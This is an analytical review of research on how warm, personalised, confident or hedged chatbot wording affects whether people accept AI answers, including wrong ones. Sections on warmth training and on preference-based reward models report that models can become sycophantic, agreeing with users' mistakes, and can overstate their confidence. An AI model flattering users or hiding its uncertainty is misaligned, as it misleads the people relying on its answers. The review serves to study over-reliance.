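Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that human-like features have a modest average effect on attitudes, with weaker evidence for an effect on behaviour. An early one by Yee and colleagues (2007) covered 25 studies of interfaces with and without a human-like face. Pak and colleagues report its correlations as 0.16 for people's opinions of the interface and 0.09 for their performance. Squaring these gives the share of variation a face explained, about 2.6% for opinions and 0.8% for performance. (Pak and colleagues print the second figure as 0.008%, apparently a conversion error.) Carter and colleagues instead give 2% for both, which is still small.

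Human-like design in robots has a stronger effect on attitudes than on task performance. In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of human-robot interaction and found a medium-sized benefit of human-like design overall, but no benefit for task performance. Many of the outcomes were perceptions of the robot, so the overall figure is not an estimate of how much more often people would accept its advice.

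*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found that human-like cues affected trust more when the agent was a servant than when it was a collaborator, and more when people interacted with it remotely than on site. Chatbots are usually remote and often present themselves as assistants, so both findings suggest that human-like cues could raise trust in them more than in a robot on a factory floor. But these findings come from comparing studies that also differ in their tasks and participants, and they concern trust, not reliance.

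Individual experiments are less consistent than an average suggests. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reports mixed results from experiments on human-like qualities. Several found no significant effect on trust, or found one only under certain conditions. In one experiment, describing an adviser as more human had an effect on whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. In another, warmth increased trust in human-like chatbots more than competence did, while competence mattered more for machine-like ones.

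Knowledge of the subject may explain some of this variation. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), an experiment with 1,256 people using a financial decision aid, linked human-like design to greater trust and, through that trust, to a lower sense of risk. Among people who knew little about finance, those who saw the aid as more human-like trusted its competence more and saw less risk. Any effect on over-reliance would matter most for people with little financial knowledge, because they are the least able to recognise bad financial advice. But the experiment measured perceptions, so it cannot show whether they would follow bad advice more often.

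## Does a warm or personal chatbot style make people accept wrong answers?

Before chatbots, research on human-like automation mostly measured trust. Researchers can now use a language model to rewrite an answer in a friendlier tone and count how often people accept each version, including when the answer is wrong.

A chatbot can be made warmer through wording or through training. Warm wording adds a friendly tone to an answer without changing its facts, while warmth training changes the model so that it writes friendlier answers, and may change the facts too. Most experiments with people have tested warm wording.

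### Friendly answers to questions with conflicting sources

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, chosen at random. Online sources conflicted on many of these questions. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed a similar test later and became more famous for it.

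Some participants got neutral answers and others got warm ones. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had a chatbot rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also send the chatbot messages, which it answered live, but about 60% never sent any.

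Participants could also visit outside pages. A button opened Google's search results, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Over the whole experiment, 72% opened at least one outside page. On any one question, 36% to 38% opened none.

The table shows the estimated effect of warmth as an odds ratio. The odds of agreeing are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. A ratio of 2 means that warmth doubled the odds of agreeing.

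| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreeing, all answers | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Choosing correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Choosing correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.225 |

An odds ratio of 2.1 means that someone who would accept 40% of wrong answers from the neutral chatbot would accept about 58% from the warm one. The published standard error implies a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

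In Yazan and colleagues' study, the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and the difference could easily be chance. They emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. If the effect is real, warmth seems to make people more likely to accept answers in general, rather than less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

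With the warm chatbot, people agreed with more wrong answers but were not detectably less accurate, partly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Accuracy on these questions was somewhat lower with the warm chatbot, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether warmth was responsible.

The researchers describe the influence of warmth as indirect and subconscious. Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked the chatbot's answers, and only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people who found conflicting sources still had to choose, and the friendly tone made them more likely to side with the chatbot. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test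 it by varying how much the sources conflicted. Its estimates of checking are also too imprecise to rule out that warm answers made some people check less.

Another doubt is that the statistical analysis adjusted for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard they thought the question was for a chatbot. If warmth made a question seem easier for the chatbot, adjusting for that rating would hide part of warmth's effect. Such adjustments can also introduce differences between the groups that random assignment had prevented. The result is still the most direct evidence so far that warm wording increases over-reliance, and it justifies repeating the experiment with more questions.

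### Advice with no right answer

In another experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the same three researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, found no such effect on decisions. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants talked to an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Before and after the conversation, they decided whether to approve the recommended budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

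The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. Its warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The researchers also varied contextualisation, or framing a message in terms of the recipient's background. The contextualised assistant explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Moved from approval to rejection, share of all participants | Same, share of those who first approved | Average fall in confidence in the experts |
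|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 40% | 60% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, contextualised | 38% | 54% | 4.4 points |
| Warm, not contextualised | 41% | 58% | 4.0 points |
| Warm, contextualised | 44% | 56% | 8.2 points |

Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed decisions. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57% switched in both the warm-assistant and neutral-assistant groups. Based on a rough calculation from the published counts, the true difference could be up to about 11 percentage points in either direction.

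Confidence in the experts fell most after a conversation with the neutral assistant that made no personal references. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the assistant about 8 points less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as adding neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Emojis may make the assistant look incompetent in a serious discussion, and personal references may suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

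Neither the experts nor the assistant was right, so a switch to rejection counts as reliance but not over-reliance. It is also unclear how many participants switched because the assistant was an AI. Participants heard from the experts first and the assistant last, and no group read the counterarguments on a plain page or heard them from a person. Any source making the same case might have persuaded as many people. The experiment therefore doesn't support the abstract's suggestion that people defer more readily to an AI assistant than to an expert.

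After the conversation, people who reported higher AI literacy were more likely to follow the assistant's advice to reject the flood budget, even though they rated the assistant as less honest and more biased. The researchers measured literacy by asking how familiar people were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", so the score may partly reflect confidence. In the quiz with conflicting sources, people who scored higher on a similar scale were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. These findings are compatible because following the advice on the budget was not a mistake.

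Rahman and colleagues also separated manner from personal relevance in a decision with several defensible answers. They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies, using real market data with the companies' names removed. An AI, also built on GPT-5.4, then argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had fixed in advance regardless of the participant's choice. Participants then ranked the companies again.

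Style-based personalisation matched the AI's manner to the participant's personality. Highly extraverted people, for example, got exclamation marks and emojis. Context-based personalisation tied the AI's arguments to facts about the participant, such as their work, age, household, income or values. The AI used about the same amount of the evidence with and without each kind of personalisation, according to a second language model's ratings of the transcripts.

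Context-based personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Style-based personalisation raised the share who changed from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. It also did not bring people any closer to the AI's ranking on average.

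The test of style may have been weak. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the AI's style suited them at 5.23 with matching and 4.72 without it. The gap was much larger for context, where the corresponding ratings were 5.57 and 3.39. Matching a person's style also differs from being warm, since a reserved person would get a more reserved AI.

People who received context-based personalisation felt more influenced by the AI, and recognising the influence did not cancel it out. They did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy or likeable. The personalisation did not affect every measure, however. People's ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company shifted towards the AI's favourite by about the same amount with or without it.

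### Does it matter what people think they are talking to?

A friendly tone may affect reliance by changing what people believe about a chatbot. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such beliefs in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, without changing the chatbot's wording. Participants watched either a roughly five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video.

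In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led participants to attribute more thoughts, intentions and feelings to language models, but it did not increase their trust in the models' output. Trust averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video.

A follow-up with 604 people measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult two-option factual questions after reading an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving is banned there. Everyone saw answers from the same prepared set.

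| Video | Final answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences were not significant (p = 0.487). The companion video changed what people believed about language models but did not detectably change how often they accepted the answers. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the videos affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently, so they could have missed a decline in people's ability to tell the two apart.

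The machine video had a narrower effect, making people less likely to agree with answers that contradicted themselves. Averaged over all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones, but those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory ones. The researchers suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may keep people vigilant. But half of the contradictory answers gave the right option, so this wariness would also have led people to reject some right answers.

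Credibility ratings suggest that the effect of a friendly manner depends on which trait the chatbot shows. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, showed 190 people conversations about sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. GPT-4 had been told to rewrite the answers to express more or less of one personality trait while keeping the facts the same. People found the information more credible when the chatbot seemed conscientious or agreeable, and less credible when it seemed extraverted or neurotic.

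This experiment measured participants' opinions, and they rated the information before they rated the chatbot's personality. Finding a recipe convincing may therefore have led someone to judge the chatbot conscientious. The researchers also did not deliberately add errors, so the experiment did not test whether an agreeable manner makes false information more believable.

People may prefer a human-like chatbot when they know it could mislead them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 people in the US about ChatGPT and Google. Participants rated how far they agreed that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, "despite incorrect or misleading information". Daily users of both services averaged 3.52 out of 5, compared with 2.72 for people who used only Google daily.

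The survey doesn't show that human-likeness leads people to accept errors. Daily ChatGPT users had already chosen it, and they gave almost the same rating (3.54) when the stated reason was ease of use rather than human-likeness. People saying they would tolerate some errors is also different from their failing to notice a particular one.

### Why warmth matters in some experiments and not others

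| Study | What changed | Were the facts the same? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Praise, emotional words, emojis | Yes, in the first answer | Behaviour: answers chosen | More agreement with wrong answers |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise and emojis; references to background | Same counterarguments | Decision about a fictional budget | No detectable effect on decisions |
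| Rahman and colleagues | Matched style; arguments tied to personal facts | Same market data and recommendation | Ranking of real but unnamed stocks | Clear effect of context, none established for style |
| Chen and colleagues | A video about language models | Yes, and the same wording | Behaviour: answers chosen | No overall effect |
| Byeon and colleagues | Personality expressed in the answer | Intended to be the same | Opinion: credibility | Depended on the trait |
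| *Personality over Precision* | Nothing (a survey) | No answers shown | Opinion: stated preference | Daily ChatGPT users more willing to accept errors |

Of these studies, only *The Decision to Verify* gave people warm and neutral versions of wrong answers and recorded which answers they chose. The others can show whether style affects influence or opinion, but they cannot directly contradict its finding about warm wording and errors.

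*Personalized to Persuade* suggests that warmth makes people accept an AI's answers mainly when they are uncertain. It also suggests that uncertainty may have mattered little to its participants, because a wrong decision about a fictional city had no consequences for them. This explanation is not entirely convincing, since the stakes in the quiz were also low, with a wrong answer costing people at most ten pence. The more important difference may be that the quiz had right answers and conflicting sources. People had to decide which source to believe, and a friendly tone could influence that choice.

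How each study recorded decisions also affects which changes of mind it could detect. Someone's confidence in a group of experts can fall by several points without changing their decision from yes to no. A ranking of three companies can show a smaller change of mind, such as swapping the top two.

Context probably affected the stock rankings but not decisions about the flood budget because it was personally relevant only to the stock choice. An analogy from someone's hobby has no bearing on whether a flood budget is too large, whereas their age or a preference for lasting investments over quick profits does affect which stock suits them. The tailored AI in Rahman and colleagues' experiment therefore gave people reasons that the untailored version left out, even though the market data were the same. Changing a ranking in response may have been sensible, so the effect isn't purely one of presentation.

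A friendly style may also combine cues that have opposite effects on credibility. A message that opens with "Amazing question!" and ends with emojis can seem both agreeable and extraverted. Byeon and colleagues linked an agreeable manner to higher credibility and an extraverted one to lower credibility, so the overall effect may depend on which impression is stronger. A gentle tone without emojis might produce a different result from the warm chatbots in these experiments.

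The differences in warmth were modest as well. In the quiz, people rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm chatbot's at 5.66. For the flood budget, the ratings were 4.49 and 5.41. Both neutral versions scored above the midpoint, so the experiments compared fairly friendly chatbots with friendlier ones. They don't show how people would respond to a curt chatbot or to a table of figures.

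Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The flood-budget counts are compatible with warmth multiplying the odds of switching by anything from about 0.6 to 1.6. The range for agreeing with a wrong answer in the quiz was 1.1 to 3.9. Both results are compatible with an odds ratio of 1.3, which would raise acceptance from 50% to about 57%. An effect of that size would matter for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could easily go undetected in an experiment with a few hundred people.

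### When warmth changes the answer itself

In the experiments on warm wording, researchers largely kept the content fixed and varied the tone. A company that wants a friendlier product may instead train its model to be warm. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher at the University of Oxford found that this training could make models less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Yazan and colleagues note that even training a model to show surface-level cues of warmth can have these effects.

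The Oxford result concerns the quality of the models' answers, so it does not by itself show that people rely on a warm model more. But a less accurate model gives people more wrong answers to accept, even if they are no more inclined to accept any particular one:

**Wrong answers accepted** = number of answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and people accept 60% of the wrong ones, or 60 answers. If friendlier wording raises that acceptance rate to 70%, they accept 70 wrong answers. If training the chatbot to be warmer also raises its error rate to 15%, they accept 105. In this invented example, most of the increase comes from the additional errors, not from people's response to the tone.

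Sycophancy creates another problem, which experiments on warm wording are poorly suited to detect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, and says they are fairly sure the answer is yes. A sycophantic chatbot may agree, leaving the person more confident in their original mistake. Neither RAIR nor RSR counts such cases.

Several of the experiments were designed to prevent sycophancy. The researchers wrote the quiz answers in advance, did not tell the flood-budget assistant what the participant had decided, and fixed the stock rankings before each conversation. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of wording, but it removes one way a friendly chatbot could mislead people in ordinary use.

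Developers can also instruct an existing model to be friendly, without retraining it, but this may still change the content of its answers. The flood-budget assistant worked this way, though the researchers limited the changes by supplying the arguments and a template for the answers. Contextualised answers were still about 21 words longer than the others, and both warmth and contextualisation made the text easier to read.

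An experiment with three groups could separate the effect of warm wording from the effect of warmth training. The first group would receive an ordinary model's answers, the second the same answers rewritten in a warm tone, and the third answers from a model trained to be warm. If the rewrites matched the trained model's tone, a difference between the first two groups would show the effect of wording, and a difference between the second and third would show the effect of changed content. Participants would need to state their own view before asking, so that the researchers could count how often the trained model endorsed a mistake and how often people then kept it.

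## How do confident wording, hedging and length change reliance?

Unlike a friendly opening, a phrase like "I'm not sure" can give people information about whether an answer is right. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between a machine's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a machine is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, as are about 30% of those it gives with 30% confidence.

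### A model that always sounds certain

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The first 50 are on a subject it handles well, and it gets 45 of them right. Its answers to the other 50 are mostly guesses, and 15 are right. The table compares three ways of wording the same 100 answers.

| Wording | Calibrated? | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain" every time | No | Believe it, and accept 40 wrong answers |
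| "I'm 60% sure" every time | Yes | Accept everything, including 40 wrong answers, or look up all 100 |
| "I'm 90% sure" on the first 50, "I'm 30% sure" on the rest | Yes | Accept the first 50, including 5 wrong answers, and look up the other 50 |

Saying "60% sure" every time is accurate, but it doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two common measures are:

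- **Calibration error** = average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence
- **AUC** (area under the curve) = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model that always sounds certain has a calibration error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and an AUC of 0.5. Saying "60% sure" every time removes the calibration error but leaves the AUC at 0.5. Varying the confidence between 90% and 30% also removes the calibration error and raises the AUC to 0.81.

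Real models can be about as overconfident as this invented one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a task in which an AI system picks puzzle pieces from a person's description. The model assigned its own moves an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% were right, and the calibration error was 0.44. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the calibration error was only 0.15. So the model could estimate its own uncertainty fairly well, but its messages rarely showed any doubt to the people working with it.

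### How people read answers with no stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge a model's answers from its ordinary explanations. They showed 122 people in the United States 40 questions each, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer being right.

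The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), while readers' estimates were only slightly better than guessing (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so anyone who judged by a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

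Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, isolated the effect of wording by asking 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showing them only the opening of an AI agent's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident and about 10% of the time when it was hedged, as in "I think it's". They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", and didn't mention confidence.

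Participants had little information besides the wording, and they could choose to look up an answer without penalty. The figures therefore show how people interpret these phrases, but the phrases probably have a smaller effect when people can read a full answer.

In three further versions, each with 25 new people, participants saw full answers to 50 questions and got feedback after each one. In one version, confident wording appeared only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. In another, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded, and people relied on such answers 73% of the time. The wording matched the answers' correctness for the remaining 30 questions, but people made the right choice only 86% of the time. In the third, the early fault was needless hedging on right answers, and people later made the right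 choice 98% of the time.

Early overconfidence may therefore do more lasting harm than early underconfidence. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users might do worse in every version. A later paper, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), also reports over-reliance in languages other than English.

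### Hedges in answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in full answers to eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", but the rest of the text was identical. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The analysis covered 404 people, all of whom could also search the internet.

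| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Same, when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Same, when the AI was wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Final accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

(The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the rows don't average out exactly.)

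Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted 52% of wrong answers with first-person hedges, compared with 67% without hedges, and about as many right answers. Poelitz and colleagues incorrectly cite this experiment as showing that hedges reduce acceptance without improving accuracy.

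The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a right answer was as likely to have one as a wrong answer. The hedges could help only by making people think harder or check other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

The results are less favourable when hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within the same group. With impersonal hedges, people accepted 83% of hedged right answers and 95% of unhedged ones. They accepted 52% of hedged wrong answers and 67% of unhedged ones. Acceptance of hedged answers was lower by similar amounts for right and wrong answers (12 and 15 percentage points), which looks more like general wariness than better discernment. First-person hedges had smaller effects, about 4 points for right answers and 8 for wrong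 ones.

People in the first-person group also accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges. Occasional hedges may make people more careful with a system's other answers, though the experiment did not test this directly. If they do, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within a group underestimates the benefit of hedging.

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly affected agreement and accuracy, while impersonal hedges did not. They conclude from this that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference in either outcome. On individual answers, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

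First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. A company might therefore be reluctant to adopt first-person hedges even if they reduce over-reliance.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment and suggests that designers use first-person hedges. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that", includes a number, but Kim and colleagues did not test numerical hedges. The guidance also recommends that designers test hedges with their own users, because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

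### Placing hedges where the errors are

Hedges should help people more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task. In each exchange, a person described a piece, and the AI system placed one and reported back. Participants judged whether the system had chosen the intended piece and said how they would respond. Most could not see the piece the system had placed.

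People who saw the system's original messages accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Another group saw messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge when the move was wrong. That group accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, and the researchers report that the changes had little effect on acceptance of right moves.

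The drop from 78% to 36% reflects two changes, precise descriptions and hedges. People may be able to tell from a precise description alone that the system has picked the wrong piece, although the researchers report that the hedges were especially effective. The researchers could place the hedges so accurately only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

Another group saw the same descriptions with hedges placed according to the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

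This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, in which randomly placed hedges raised accuracy. The difference may be that people answering medical questions could look for the answer elsewhere, while people judging the puzzle had only the exchange to go on. A hedge that leads someone to check a better source can help even if the original answer was right. The studies also differed in what they measured, since the puzzle study recorded what people said they would do, not what they did in a live task.

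### Percentages, frequencies and dot plots

Verbal hedges are imprecise, since one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A percentage avoids this problem, but Kim and colleagues point out that even experts often misinterpret numbers and graphs of uncertainty.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared numerical formats for showing an AI model's confidence. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged 15 images of skin lesions as benign or cancerous, saw the model's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The model was right on 12 of the 15. Some people saw only its suggestion. Others also saw its confidence as a raw percentage, a percentage adjusted to be better calibrated, or the adjusted figure expressed as a frequency.

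The table covers cases where a person's first answer was right and the model's suggestion was wrong.

| Display | Switched to the wrong suggestion | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 8 of 18 (44%) | 0.56 |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0.50 |
| Adjusted percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | 0.39 |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | 0.43 |

None of the formats reduced over-reliance, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.722). But the experiment had so few cases that it could have missed a large effect. A rough calculation from these counts suggests the frequency display could have changed switching to wrong suggestions by anywhere from an 18 percentage point decrease to a 44 point increase.

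With the frequency display, people who disagreed with the model switched more often when it was more confident (p < 0.001). Cao and colleagues found no such relationship with either percentage display. The frequency display also seemed to prevent false reassurance. When a person and the model agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by 13 points out of 100 when people saw only the suggestion and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency.

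The frequency display did not give the same information as the percentage. If the model is calibrated and 72% confident that a lesion is benign, about 72 of 100 such predictions should be right. But the display showed that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers got the 51 by multiplying the confidence by itself (0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518).

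This calculation lowers the numbers and widens the gaps between them, so confidence levels of 60% and 90% become 36 and 81 cases out of 100. People may have responded to these changes rather than to the frequency format itself.

No format can help much when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In one case, the model's raw confidence that a cancerous lesion was benign was 94%, although 86% of participants had initially judged the lesion correctly. Reporting the model's confidence accurately would encourage those participants to abandon a correct answer.

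Other experiments with numerical and graphical confidence have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite one in which numerical confidence improved people's performance. They also cite a house valuation study in which quantile dot plots, where each dot represents an equally likely outcome, led people to slow down and think more analytically. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but did not improve their decisions. The machine was least confident on cases that people also found difficult, so when people rejected its advice, their own answers were little better.

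The level of detail at which uncertainty is shown can also matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word) increased agreement with the AI. Showing it for the AI's whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

It is unclear whether words or numbers reduce over-reliance more, because these experiments did not compare the same estimate in both forms. A direct test could show some people "I'm not sure, but" and others "I'm 55% sure that" before the same answers, then count how often each group accepted right and wrong ones. A third group could see the percentage as a dot plot. The test would need many more wrong answers than the skin cancer experiment had.

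### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the length of an explanation affects how much people believe it. They had the models rewrite their explanations to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had 64 to 115. Each of the 179 participants saw a mixture of versions.

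People thought an answer was more likely to be right when it was worded more confidently or had a longer explanation. But longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

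Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. That fits the results, but most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to assess the reasons given. Someone who knows the subject might find a mistake in a long explanation that they could not detect from a short one.

Length may therefore confound comparisons of chatbots with plain displays. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, the extra text in GPT-4's replies may account for some of the difference between the chat and the dashboard.

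The researchers also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as when an answer with low internal confidence came with "I am not sure". In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on the ordinary explanations. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a system that consistently worded its answers this way.

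Better estimates did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting an answer helps only if a person knows or can find a better one. People could search in the medical experiment, which may explain why accuracy rose there.

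### How often models admit that they don't know

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found that they rarely mentioned uncertainty unless asked to. Across prompts that asked for a statement of confidence, step-by-step reasoning or both, 20% of replies contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge. The wording gave readers some useful information, since 53% of the confident replies were right compared with 32% of the hedged ones, but nearly half of the confident replies were still wrong.

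Zhou and colleagues trace much of this overconfidence to training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with it. One reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In its training data, people had also chosen hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. Such training would therefore discourage hedging even when an answer is doubtful.

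Overconfidence may also come from how models produce text. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, it may continue with whatever explanation best fits that answer, and so sound more certain than its internal confidence justifies.

More recent research suggests that models still hedge poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models hedged little and used hedging phrases inconsistently. Although instructions in the puzzle task were often ambiguous, GPT-5 asked for clarification after 16.7% of them and GPT-4.1 after only 3.5%.

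A model can also avoid misleading people by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models give a wrong answer when they should have admitted that they didn't know:

**Hallucination rate** = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Models now differ widely on this measure. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis's October page, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

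The rate can also change quickly between versions of a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The company changed its set of questions in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. Models may guess partly because many tests reward it. A test with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers an incentive to have their models attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

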